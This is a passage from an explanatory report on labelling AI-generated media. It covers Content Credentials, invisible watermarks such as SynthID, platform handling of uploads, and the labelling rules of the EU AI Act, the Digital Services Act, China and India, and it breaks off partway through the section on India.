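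The creator then crops the picture. If the editing software supports Content Credentials, it adds a record of the crop, computes a hash of the cropped picture and signs the result with its own key. A verifier can read both steps but fully check only the latest one, because the uncropped picture is no longer in the file and its hash can't be recomputed. Instead, the editing software checks OpenAI's credential when it opens the image and stores the outcome in the new record, so the verifier relies on that software for the earlier part of the history.

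If the editor doesn't support the standard, it may discard the credential or leave it attached to the cropped picture. If the credential stays, a verifier can still read that AI made the image, but the hash won't match. The mismatch shows that something changed after OpenAI signed the file, but not whether someone trimmed the sky or replaced the entire picture. The creator can partly repair the record by opening the image in an editor that does support the standard and signs the picture as it now stands. In its plain-language explainer, C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop.

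Next, the creator uploads the tornado picture. Social media platforms usually resize and compress what they receive, producing versions for different screens and connections. These versions look the same as the original to a person, but their data is different, so their hashes are too. A credential copied from the original would therefore fail verification, and many platforms drop it anyway. Someone who downloads the picture from the feed then has a convincing image with no record of its origin.

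The record disappears because of how platforms process uploads, but a platform can read the credential on arrival and show a label, as YouTube, TikTok and Meta do for some files. The standard also lets a platform sign a new credential for each compressed version and list the original as an ingredient. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, suggest that platforms explore this, and that they let users download the full record even if the feed has room only for a short notice.

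A screenshot is harder to deal with because the phone creates a new file from the pixels on the screen and copies nothing else from the original. However careful the platform is, it can't find OpenAI's credential in the new file. A screenshot can carry a mark of its origin only if the mark is in the pixels.

### How invisible watermarks work

The best-documented example is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which uses two AI models, an encoder and a decoder. After a generator finishes an image, the encoder slightly changes the pixels in a pattern people can't see. The decoder later estimates whether a picture contains the pattern, without needing the original for comparison. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image generator, which makes it easier for Google to offer SynthID to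 other companies.

Testing a hash is exact, but reading a watermark is a statistical judgement, so it needs a threshold, as a detector does. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems at settings where 0.1% of unmarked images wrongly tested positive. At that rate, a platform that checked 100 million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. A large platform would presumably need a stricter threshold, or a decoder that gives no result in borderline cases.

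Designers want a watermark to be imperceptible, survive editing, and carry information beyond its own presence, but these goals conflict. A stronger signal survives more editing but is easier to see. Carrying more information, called a larger payload, makes the watermark harder to recover intact. Each added bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 20 bits allow about a million (2^20).

Google tests SynthID against everyday changes such as compression, simple geometric changes and image effects. Withstanding deliberate attempts to remove or fake the watermark is much harder. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers to defeat even the best current watermarks, and they criticise laws that require watermarks to be practically permanent.

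Ordinary editing can remove a weaker watermark. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's public checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication. Meta replied that the checker was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

#### Using a watermark to find the lost record

A watermark has room for much less information than a Content Credential, but it can hold a reference number. The generator stores a copy of a picture's credential in an online repository and puts the copy's reference number in the watermark. When someone finds the picture without its credential, software can read the number and fetch the copy. C2PA calls a credential that software can find this way "durable".

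Software can also search the repository with a fingerprint, which it computes from the picture, like a hash. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays the same or nearly the same after small changes to the picture. It adds nothing to the file. But different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person look at any match.

Finding a record doesn't prove that it describes the picture being viewed. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results a verifier could get from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of them required a hash match, either with a credential still attached to the file or with one recovered through the watermark. A tornado picture that a platform has compressed doesn't produce such a match. Young and colleagues advise against showing the public low-confidence results, because people may trust them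 too much.

For an AI label, that advice may be too cautious. A watermark that leads back to OpenAI's record is good evidence that the picture derives from an image that OpenAI's software generated or edited, which is most of what an "AI-generated" label is meant to convey. It can't confirm that nobody altered the town's name on a road sign afterwards. A label based only on the watermark also can't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented scene, whereas the full credential could show which areas changed.

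#### Marks that only their maker can read

A platform needs the right decoder to read another company's watermark. Young and colleagues distinguish between private watermarks, which only a small group can read; restricted ones, which selected partners can read; and public ones, which anyone can check. TikTok introduced its watermark as a private one.

If the tornado video reaches TikTok with OpenAI's credential intact and someone later reposts a copy without the credential, TikTok can still recognise the copy by the watermark TikTok added. Instagram can't use that watermark, although it could have read OpenAI's original credential.

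Companies have a reason to keep watermark checkers private: anyone trying to defeat a watermark can use a public checker to find out whether they have succeeded. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards before companies open one. Meta has taken the opposite approach in a research project, Meta Seal, by publishing open-source watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text. This lets any platform build a watermark reader, but it also lets attackers study the design. Which approach is better probably depends on whether a watermark mainly has to survive careless reposting or determined attackers.

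### What a valid credential proves

A credential that passes every check shows that a particular signer made particular statements about the file, and that nobody has changed those statements or the protected parts of the file since. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. According to C2PA's explainer, provenance alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

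A camera's credential can confirm that a picture came from the camera without confirming that the event it appears to show took place. If a film crew photographs a miniature town in front of a fake tornado, the camera can validly sign the picture even though no tornado struck a town. The credential also doesn't cover a false caption that someone adds when posting the picture.

Credentials can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In one scenario, someone deliberately recreates the problem with Meta's "Made with AI" label by making an insignificant AI edit to a real photograph, so that a brief AI notice casts doubt on the whole picture. They recommend showing where the edit occurred and, if possible, a small image of the original. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so this criticism comes from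 one of the standard's backers.

#### Disagreement over how secure the system is

Even the narrow guarantee about signers and statements is disputed. C2PA says in its FAQs that faking a credential is infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the cryptography is sound but argue that the rules for using it leave gaps. They found that time-stamps and some unprotected information could change without a verifier detecting it, and that verifiers sometimes gave contradictory results for the same file.

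They also found problems with revocation, which means withdrawing a certificate after someone misuses or steals a key. After a researcher showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one verifier on C2PA's approved list still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA recommends including a certificate's status in the credential, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that verifiers don't have to check it. They found that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, includes some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

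The Nikon case is convincing evidence that people can obtain a false credential without breaking the cryptography. This matters more for notices such as YouTube's "Captured with a camera" than for AI labels. A false camera credential is very useful for passing off an AI image as a photograph, but people who only want to avoid an AI label don't need to forge anything, because a file with no mark often goes unlabeled.

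#### What a missing credential proves

A missing credential doesn't show whether AI made the content. Most authentic photographs have never had one, and AI images can lose theirs in an ordinary upload. OpenAI applies this principle in its public checker, which doesn't rule out OpenAI as an image's source when it finds neither a credential nor a watermark (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

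C2PA is slightly less firm. Its explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, then gives the better advice that they should assume nothing from missing credentials alone.

### Who uses the marks in late 2026

Most of the large AI companies now mark at least some of their output. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024. It began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to supported audio by the end of July. By May 2026, Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Google also adds Content Credentials to the output of a growing number of its AI tools.

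Other companies are adopting SynthID too. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners alongside OpenAI. Apple may not have adopted it yet, since Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the public detector will cover Apple "soon".

The companies' public checkers mostly read their own marks:

| Company | Marks on its AI content | What its public checkers read |
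|---|---|---|
| **Google** | SynthID; Content Credentials from many tools | SynthID from Google and partners; Content Credentials, in the Gemini app |
| **OpenAI** | Content Credentials; SynthID on images and supported audio | Both marks, in images and audio from OpenAI |
| **Meta** | Its own watermark, Content Seal | Content Seal, in images, video and audio |
| **TikTok and its parent ByteDance** | Content Credentials; an invisible watermark | Both marks, in images and video from ByteDance's tools |

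OpenAI's checker didn't accept video when EBU Spotlight reviewed it in 2026, so journalists were trying still frames instead. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several checkers. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports that signatories to an EU code of practice must make their checking systems work together by 2 February 2027.

Platforms need to check files automatically and in large numbers, so a web page that tests one picture at a time is no use to them. OpenAI opened its checker to other companies' software in July 2026, and Google launched a similar service in May with a group of trusted partners. A platform without its own decoder can therefore increasingly use another company's to read these watermarks.

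Camera makers are also adopting the standard, but to show that a picture began as a photograph. Young and colleagues list models from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to add Content Credentials in its built-in camera app, and in May 2026 Google announced that it would extend them to video on Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. It also said that Instagram would start labelling camera-captured media.

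TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to its steering committee on 27 July 2026. According to C2PA (2026), TikTok will help guide the standard's technical development. Google, Meta and OpenAI already had seats, so the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram now all help run the project whose records they have to preserve and display.

A platform's seat on the committee is weak evidence of how it handles uploaded files. Google and Meta already had seats in October 2025, when The Washington Post found that their platforms removed the credential from its test video. Audits can measure how often platforms turn readable marks into visible labels.

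### People who film abuses

A detailed record of a file's origin can endanger the person who made the file. Someone who films police violence may want a court to accept the video without the police finding out who filmed it.

C2PA's explainer uses a nearly identical case to argue for the standard. A human rights defender films violence at a protest with a device that signs the footage, then sends the footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation removes information about the defender using editing software that supports the standard, and the software records that something was removed. The credential still passes verification, which improves the chances that a court will admit the video.

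The core standard also doesn't identify people. A camera's credential names the product that signed it, and adding a personal identity requires an extension. That helps, but a time, a place and a type of phone may be enough to identify someone if only a few people were there. The defender in C2PA's example also depends on the organisation to remove the right details before anyone else sees the original file.

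Protecting privacy can weaken the evidence. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the part of the file protected by the hash, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. The standard permits this so that people can remove a location later without invalidating the credential. But someone could also insert a false location, and at least one approved verifier displayed it without a warning. Golaszewski and colleagues propose additional signatures as a safer way to allow removal.

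Some witnesses' footage will carry no credential, because they film on an older phone or have switched the feature off. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of such footage as credentials spread. They single out atrocities filmed by ordinary citizens as a case where investigators may need other evidence to judge whether a video is genuine.

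## What does the EU AI Act require, and whom does it leave out?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI generators to mark the generators' output, which OpenAI and Google had begun doing before it was required. Businesses and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must also label them. But the article does not require platforms that only host other people's posts to label those posts, and it exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons. A deepfake made for personal reasons can therefore reach millions of viewers unlabelled without anyone breaking the Act.

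Article 50 is short, and most of the detail comes from two documents published in summer 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary for companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expl
ain how the Commission interprets the law. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret Article 50 differently.

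### Providers must mark what their systems make

A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU or puts it into service there under its own name. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of ChatGPT. The duty applies whether or not people pay for the system, and wherever the provider has its offices.

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic images, audio, video and text, and to make the output "detectable" as AI-made. In practice, making it detectable means giving people a tool that reads the mark. The Commission treats these as separate duties, so a company that marked every file but kept the only such tool to itself would not comply.

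The marks and the tools must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. A reliable system can tell the company's AI content from other content under normal conditions, and a robust one can still do so after editing or a deliberate attack. Interoperable tools work across companies, and effective ones give results that people can understand. Providers only have to meet these requirements as far as is technically feasible, and they can take cost and the state of the art into account. Neither Article 50 nor the code sets a maximum error rate, so whether a particular watermark is good enough is open to dispute.

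Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission's examples include removing red-eye, blurring a face, correcting colours and colourising a black-and-white film. Providers must mark face swaps and cloned voices, as well as photographs from which a person has been removed if the removal changes the meaning. If software makers follow these examples, fewer retouched photographs should carry the kind of signal that led Meta to label real photographs "Made with AI". But Article 50 doesn't stop companies from marking more than it requires.

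Open-source AI systems get no exemption, but the Commission says that Article 50(2) doesn't cover a free and open-source component on its own, such as a model released for others to build on. Someone who can run such a model at home may therefore be able to make unmarked deepfakes without any company having broken the rule.

### Deployers must label deepfakes

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The only full exception is for uses that the law authorises to fight crime.

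The same paragraph covers AI text that aims to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision on a newspaper's website. Deployers can leave the text unlabelled if somebody with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, including checking the facts, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes have no equivalent exception, so a broadcaster that airs a realistic AI reconstruction of a robbery must label it even if its editors have approved it.

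Under Article 50(5), this information must be clear and distinguishable, and it must reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. This applies to each viewer, so if people are likely to join a video halfway through, a notice at the beginning isn't enough, and the deployer should repeat it where possible.

The Commission adds that people shouldn't need a technical tool or any special action to see a label. A deployer therefore can't rely on the provider's invisible watermark, or on a notice under several layers of menus. Rijsbosch and colleagues found YouTube and Instagram labels that appeared only in the post description. If viewers have to open the description to see the label, a business that relied on it for a deepfake would probably fail to meet Article 50(5), and the business would be responsible, not the platform.

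### When is something legally a deepfake?

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that somebody would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The Commission breaks this into four conditions, and the content has to meet all of them.

1. **Resemblance.** The content must look or sound very similar to its subject, including the subject's distinctive features. It needn't be identical.
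2. **Existing.** The subject must exist, or be something that could plausibly exist or have existed. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided don't count.
3. **Persons, objects, places, entities or events.** "Entities" here means animals and other living things, so this condition excludes very little.
4. **False appearance of being authentic or truthful.** The content must be capable of misleading somebody about where it came from or whether what it shows is true.

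The Commission interprets "existing" surprisingly broadly. A photorealistic picture of a woman invented by an image generator meets the condition because she could exist, even though she doesn't. The Commission reasons that plausible inventions can deceive people too, which is true, but a company facing a fine over an invented face could reasonably argue that "existing" should have its ordinary meaning.

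The fourth condition matters most. It depends on the content as a whole, including where people will see it and what they expect to find there. Content can meet the condition even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It may be enough that the content would fool children or older people with little experience of AI, if they are a foreseeable part of the audience, because the Commission doesn't use an average viewer as its standard.

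The Commission's examples show how much turns on context:

| Deepfake | Not a deepfake |
|---|---|
| Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | An AI voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, if nobody is deceived about who is narrating |
| A product image that makes the product look better than it is | A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, if the advert doesn't mislead people about the car |
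| Two real footballers in an AI-altered scene outside what looks like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |
| A video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech | An AI cartoon of a historical event |

The video of an invented tornado approaching a real town meets all four conditions if someone presents it as real footage. The town exists, a tornado could plausibly strike it, and viewers would take the video for a recording.

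This test doesn't match any of the platforms' rules. It covers still images, so a company that posts a photorealistic AI picture of a hotel it hasn't built yet may have to label it on Instagram, even though Meta's disclosure rule exempts images. But it covers only content made or altered with AI, so an interview that someone splices by hand to reverse its meaning needs a label under TikTok's and Meta's rules but not under Article 50.

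The test also mixes two ideas that are usually kept separate in labeling. A deployer's duty to label content depends largely on whether the content could deceive, which seems like the basis for a harm label, but the required label is a process label. Bontcheva and colleagues state explicitly in the code that the label isn't meant to tell people how trustworthy the content is.

### Art, fiction and satire

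A lighter rule applies if a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a film-maker who makes an actor look 30 years younger doesn't have to keep a label on screen throughout the film. Under the code, the notice can go in the opening credits, beside the video, or on an exhibition leaflet or ticket.

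The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The audience must be able to recognise the work for what it is from its style, its setting or their own expectations. The ordinary rule applies to works that are ambiguous, or that are both creative and informative. The Commission accepts as satire an altered image that mocks a politician's decisions. The lighter rule does not cover an AI image, made with no satirical or fictional purpose, of celebrities doing things they never did. It also does not cover realistic AI scenes of the Holocaust on social media, or a synthetic influencer that tests a sponsored product purely to show what it does.

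Satire can lose its context when people share it. A fake speech by a minister is obviously a joke on a comedy programme, but much less so when a stranger posts 20 seconds of it without the credits. The Commission doesn't expect deployers to plan for third parties spreading a deepfake beyond its foreseeable audience, so the programme's makers would probably have met their duty even though people who saw the clip would have no label.

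### Platforms and private individuals

In paragraph 16 of the guidelines, the Commission says that platforms and broadcasters are not deployers if they only pass on AI content that other people made. Someone becomes a deployer by deciding to use the AI system, and YouTube doesn't make that decision for its users. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people recognise AI content, but the Act doesn't require them to.

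The Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's examples in paragraph 19 include people who, in a personal capacity, make deepfakes that circulate on social media. The exemption ends once someone regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity or otherwise acts in a professional, business or freelance capacity.

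Together, the exemptions leave out both the amateur who posts a deepfake and the platform that distributes it. Each is defensible by itself. Requiring people to label every deepfake made as a private joke would be intrusive and impossible to enforce, and the EU already has a separate law for platforms.

#### The hobbyist

Suppose an amateur makes the tornado video for fun, earns nothing from it and uploads it to YouTube. The company behind the generator must mark the file. The Act does not require the amateur to label the video, and the Commission sets no audience size above which a label becomes mandatory. YouTube's rule, however, does require the amateur to disclose it.

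Data protection law, criminal law and people's rights over their own image still apply to the video despite the exemption. They could matter a great deal if it showed a real neighbour instead of a storm.

#### The monetised creator

By contrast, the owner of a storm-chasing channel that earns regular advertising revenue is acting professionally and must clearly label the synthetic tornado from the moment viewers first see it. The owner can use YouTube's disclosure tool, but remains responsible if the resulting label isn't clear and distinguishable.

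The Act covers deployers outside the EU, such as a channel in Texas, if they foresee people using the content in the EU. The Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as an example. On that reading, a very large number of creators worldwide have had a duty under EU law since August, though presumably few know it.

Some cases in between are hard to classify. One free holiday in return for a post may not be a "regular" benefit. An unpaid activist who posts political deepfakes makes no money, but it isn't obvious that campaigning is "purely personal". If the activist works under a political party's authority, the party is probably the deployer. People who run anonymous accounts for profit clearly have the duty, but an authority has to find them before it can enforce it. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*,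 argues more broadly that the rules can't by themselves address threats to European democracies such as foreign interference.

#### The advertiser

If an insurance company wants the tornado video for an advert, the duty to label it falls on the deployer, which is whoever decides how to use the AI. If the insurer commissions the advert from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency is the deployer. The agency's animators and freelancers aren't separate deployers while they work under its control. If the insurer makes the video itself, the insurer has to label it.

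The Commission accepts that the lighter rule for evidently creative or fictional work can cover some adverts, but not those that are recognisably just commercial. A cheese maker's advert showing mice arguing about cheese needs no label at all, because nobody would believe the scene was real.

#### YouTube itself

Article 50 does not require YouTube, as the host of these videos, to label any of them. It also does not prohibit YouTube from removing a file's Content Credential during processing, which The Washington Post found YouTube did in 2025.

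Google does have duties in other roles. As the provider of the Veo video generator, it must mark the output. If YouTube's marketing team makes a deepfake for a promotional campaign, Google becomes a deployer and must label the deepfake. Labelling other people's videos doesn't make it a deployer, so the Act gives it no legal reason to avoid labelling them.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

Platforms' duties on deepfakes come mainly from the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess the systemic risks their services create, including harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

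Article 35(1)(k) lists deepfake marking as one of the measures. A platform can make deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings when presented on their online interfaces" and give users an easy way to declare them. These markings are for people to see, so they are labels rather than machine-readable marks.

This provision is broader than Article 50 in two ways. It covers deceptive images, audio and video made with any tool, including the hand-spliced interview, and it applies to the platform whether an amateur or a professional posted the fake. YouTube may therefore be responsible for the hobbyist's unlabelled tornado video under the Digital Services Act, even though no one is responsible for it under the AI Act.

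The Commission describes labelling as one of the measures that platforms "may adopt", which makes the duty much weaker than a plain requirement to label AI content. A platform could argue that it controls the risk by removing the worst deepfakes or recommending them less. One unlabelled video would then prove very little, and a regulator would probably have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate.

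The two laws are supposed to work together. The Commission expects very large platforms to use the marks that providers add under Article 50(2) to identify and label AI content. As more generators mark their files and offer free tools to read the marks, platforms will find it harder to claim that they had no practical way to identify AI content.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50. Section 1 is for providers and section 2 is for deployers, and a company can sign either or both. Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. The experts published the final version on 10 June 2026.

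#### Two layers of marking

Providers who sign section 1 agree to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Both are needed, according to Bontcheva and colleagues, because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements for content that can spread online. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. A provider may switch to a single technique later if it can prove that the technique works at least as well.

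The marking system has to withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, as far as that is feasible. Until independent benchmarks exist, companies can test this against their own benchmarks, although the authorities can review the results. Signatories also promise not to deliberately strip metadata from files that people feed into their AI systems, and not to offer tools for removing marks. The code only "encourages" signatories that run social media platforms to preserve metadata there.

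Signatories must provide free tools that read their marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users and tools that are expensive to run can charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get free access. If the public may see a company's AI content, its tool must be open to the public. The tool must also delete files straight after checking them, which should reassure journalists with sensitive videos.

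Detectors, by contrast, are optional, because the drafters concluded that detectors weren't yet mature enough to meet the legal standard. Companies that offer them can restrict the results to verified experts.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark-reading tools interoperable. They could support a common method that sends a file to the right reader, put a public "signpost" in the file that shows which reader to use, or build a shared tool. Any of these would spare people from trying one company's checker after another.

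#### The EU icons

Section 2 sets out what a label should look like and where it should go. The label's main element is "AI" in capital letters. The Commission offers free icons reading "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" or just "AI", but signatories can design their own equivalents. In tests in several EU countries, users found icons with a word such as "modified" significantly more noticeable and clear.

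Signatories agree to put the label on the content itself, or in an overlay that appears to be on it, where people will notice it without having to do anything. On a video, the label must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning or another audible signal that the signatory has explained to the public.

YouTube's label on long videos may not meet this standard, because it sits below the player. The code allows a label beside the frame for artistic and satirical works, but calls for one on the picture itself for ordinary deepfakes. A creator who has signed section 2 would be safer adding the EU icon to the video before uploading it. Unlike a platform's label, the icon would also stay with the video when someone reposts it.

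#### Who has signed what

The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this finding the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). For companies that sign, the authorities will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign can comply by other means, but should expect to explain their measures in more detail, for example by comparing them with the code's. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but authorities may consider it when setting a fine.

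By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed section 1 and 219 had signed section 2, according to the European Commission. There were 266 signatories, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have signed section 1. Signatories of section 2 include advertising agencies, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

Google and Meta are not listed as signatories of section 2, and TikTok and X are not listed for either section. Google's and Meta's absence is less significant because section 2 covers deepfakes that a company makes itself, not those its users post. TikTok's absence from section 1 matters more because it offers its own AI tools. It must still comply with Article 50(2) for any tool it provides, but it can't use the code to demonstrate compliance.

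### Dates, fines and enforcement

Deployers have had to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026. Providers of new generators have had to mark their output since the same day, but an amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The February 2027 deadline for interoperable watermark reading comes from the code rather than the Act.

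Because of the late change, any generators on sale before August were still in their grace period when Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test in September. The signals on those generators' files were therefore largely voluntary under EU law, and the test can't show how many providers comply now.

The Act also doesn't require deployers to label deepfakes they made before 2 August. For text, the publication date counts, but for deepfakes the Commission refers only to when someone generated or altered them. A deepfake made in July and first posted online in December therefore seems to be exempt, and it may be hard to prove when someone made a file that has lost its metadata.

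A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion, and a creator whose small business takes in €200,000 a year could face at most €6,000. When setting the fine, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional.

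The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the maximum fine for failing to mark AI content is 3% of global revenue, and that reports of 7% come from confusing the marking rule with a ban that took effect on the same day. The higher penalty applies to AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Labelling such images doesn't make them legal.

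National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. These would include many of the best-known generators. The July amendment expanded the Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a viewer could report a business that posts unlabelled deepfakes.

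Early evidence on enforcement mostly concerns the setting up of institutions. Poland's AI enforcement office began work on 28 October and can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches and impose fines. 凤凰网 describes it as the first such national office in the EU to be fully established, which suggests that many other countries weren't ready when the duties began. The EU's common technical standards for marking were still unfinished in December.

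Some companies seem to be preparing to comply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that by late August, Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its Claude models. The long list of signatories also suggests preparation, though signing is only a promise. Audits from after 2 December will be needed to show whether providers mark their files, and they won't show how many deployers label their deepfakes.

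### Could there be too many labels?

Google and Meta both signed the code in July but complained about it when they signed. Massin, Google's head of EU government affairs, warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to find the context they need. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, feared that "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" would overwhelm people. Both also objected to the added regulatory complexity.

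The companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the problem they describe is plausible. An advert could carry the generator's visible watermark, the advertiser's EU icon and the platform's own label, all with the same meaning but different wording. Viewers might reasonably wonder whether three notices mean something worse than one. The Commission's user tests compared icon designs, so they don't show how viewers respond to several labels at once.

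The objection is much weaker against Article 50(2), because viewers can't see machine-readable marks. The code also encourages platforms to build the EU icon, or an equivalent that meets the same standard, into their upload screens, so that a single label could satisfy both the platform's rule and the law. Google and Meta could partly fix the problem by doing this on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, without waiting for the rules to change.

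## Which laws put the labelling duty on the platform?

China and India require platforms to look for AI content in users' posts and label it, but the EU's AI Act does not. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the information about a file's origin that is embedded in it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's law. It puts the labelling duty on businesses that offer AI products or services, so a platform doesn't have to label someone else's deepfake just because it hosts it.

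### China

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes made with AI, according to an unofficial English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The duty falls first on the AI company, which must put a machine-readable marking in the file's metadata with the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. For some kinds of output, it must also add a visible notice. Users can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but the company must then make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. The measures allow no such exception for the metadata marking.

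When someone uploads the file, the platform must check the metadata and label the post according to what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What the label must convey |
|---|---|
| A marking in the metadata that identifies the content as AI-made | The content is AI-made |
| No marking, but the uploader declares that it is AI-made | The content may be AI-made |
| No marking or declaration, but a visible AI notice or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-made |

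Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, must label the fake tornado video as AI-made if someone uploads it with the marking intact. If the uploader has lost the marking by recording the screen, the label depends on whether they admit using AI or Douyin detects it.

The wording for declared content is surprisingly cautious, given that the uploader has admitted using AI. This may be because a platform can't confirm a declaration without a marking, and someone could discredit genuine footage by declaring it AI-made.

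In all three cases, the platform must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata, which the next platform can then read. The platforms that The Washington Post tested in 2025 instead stripped the metadata record.

The measures are broader than the EU's rules in other ways too. Amateurs must declare AI content when they post it. Their duty and the platform's apply whether or not the content looks real, so an AI-generated cartoon of a talking bear needs a label. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously removing, altering, faking or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

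A mandatory national standard accompanies the measures and, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, specifies details such as the width of visible labels and how to embed the metadata in different file formats. A foreign generator's Content Credential may not follow that format, so a Chinese platform might have to rely on the uploader or its own detector.

The measures set no fines of their own, and Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws and the authorities that enforce them. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Douyin, the social network Xiaohongshu and AI companies including DeepSeek had introduced watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools when the rules began. That shows large companies responded, but not what share of AI posts they label. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram don't operate in mainland China, so even good data on Douyin would be only indirect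 evidence about them.

### India

India amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026). The final version is narrower than the draft the government published in October 2025 because it excludes routine and good-faith uses of AI, as the legal site Mondaq reports.

The main labelling duty applies to platforms with more than five million users, according to LexisNexis (2026). Before a post goes live, these platforms must ask whether the content is synthetic, verify the answer and label the content if it is synthetic (SCC Online, 2026). Chambers and Partners adds that they must verify the answer with appropriate technical measures.

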